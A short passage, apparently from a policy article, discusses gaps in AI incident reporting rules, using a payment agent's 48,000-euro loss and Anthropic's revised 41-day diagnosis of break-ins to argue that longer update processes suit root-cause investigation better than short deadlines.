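The company that lost 48,000 euros would probably not have to report the incident under any of these rules. A payment agent is not normally a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, and the American laws apply to the model's developer. If the same weakness affected hundreds of companies, each might treat its loss as a private matter, and the developer might never learn of the pattern.

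A short deadline helps to warn others but is poorly suited to establishing causes. Anthropic took 41 days to replace its first diagnosis of the break-ins with a substantially different one, so a regulator that closed the case after 15 days would have kept the first diagnosis on file. The Code's series of updates suits this kind of investigation better, if someone at the AI Office compares the final report with the first and asks the company to explain what changed.
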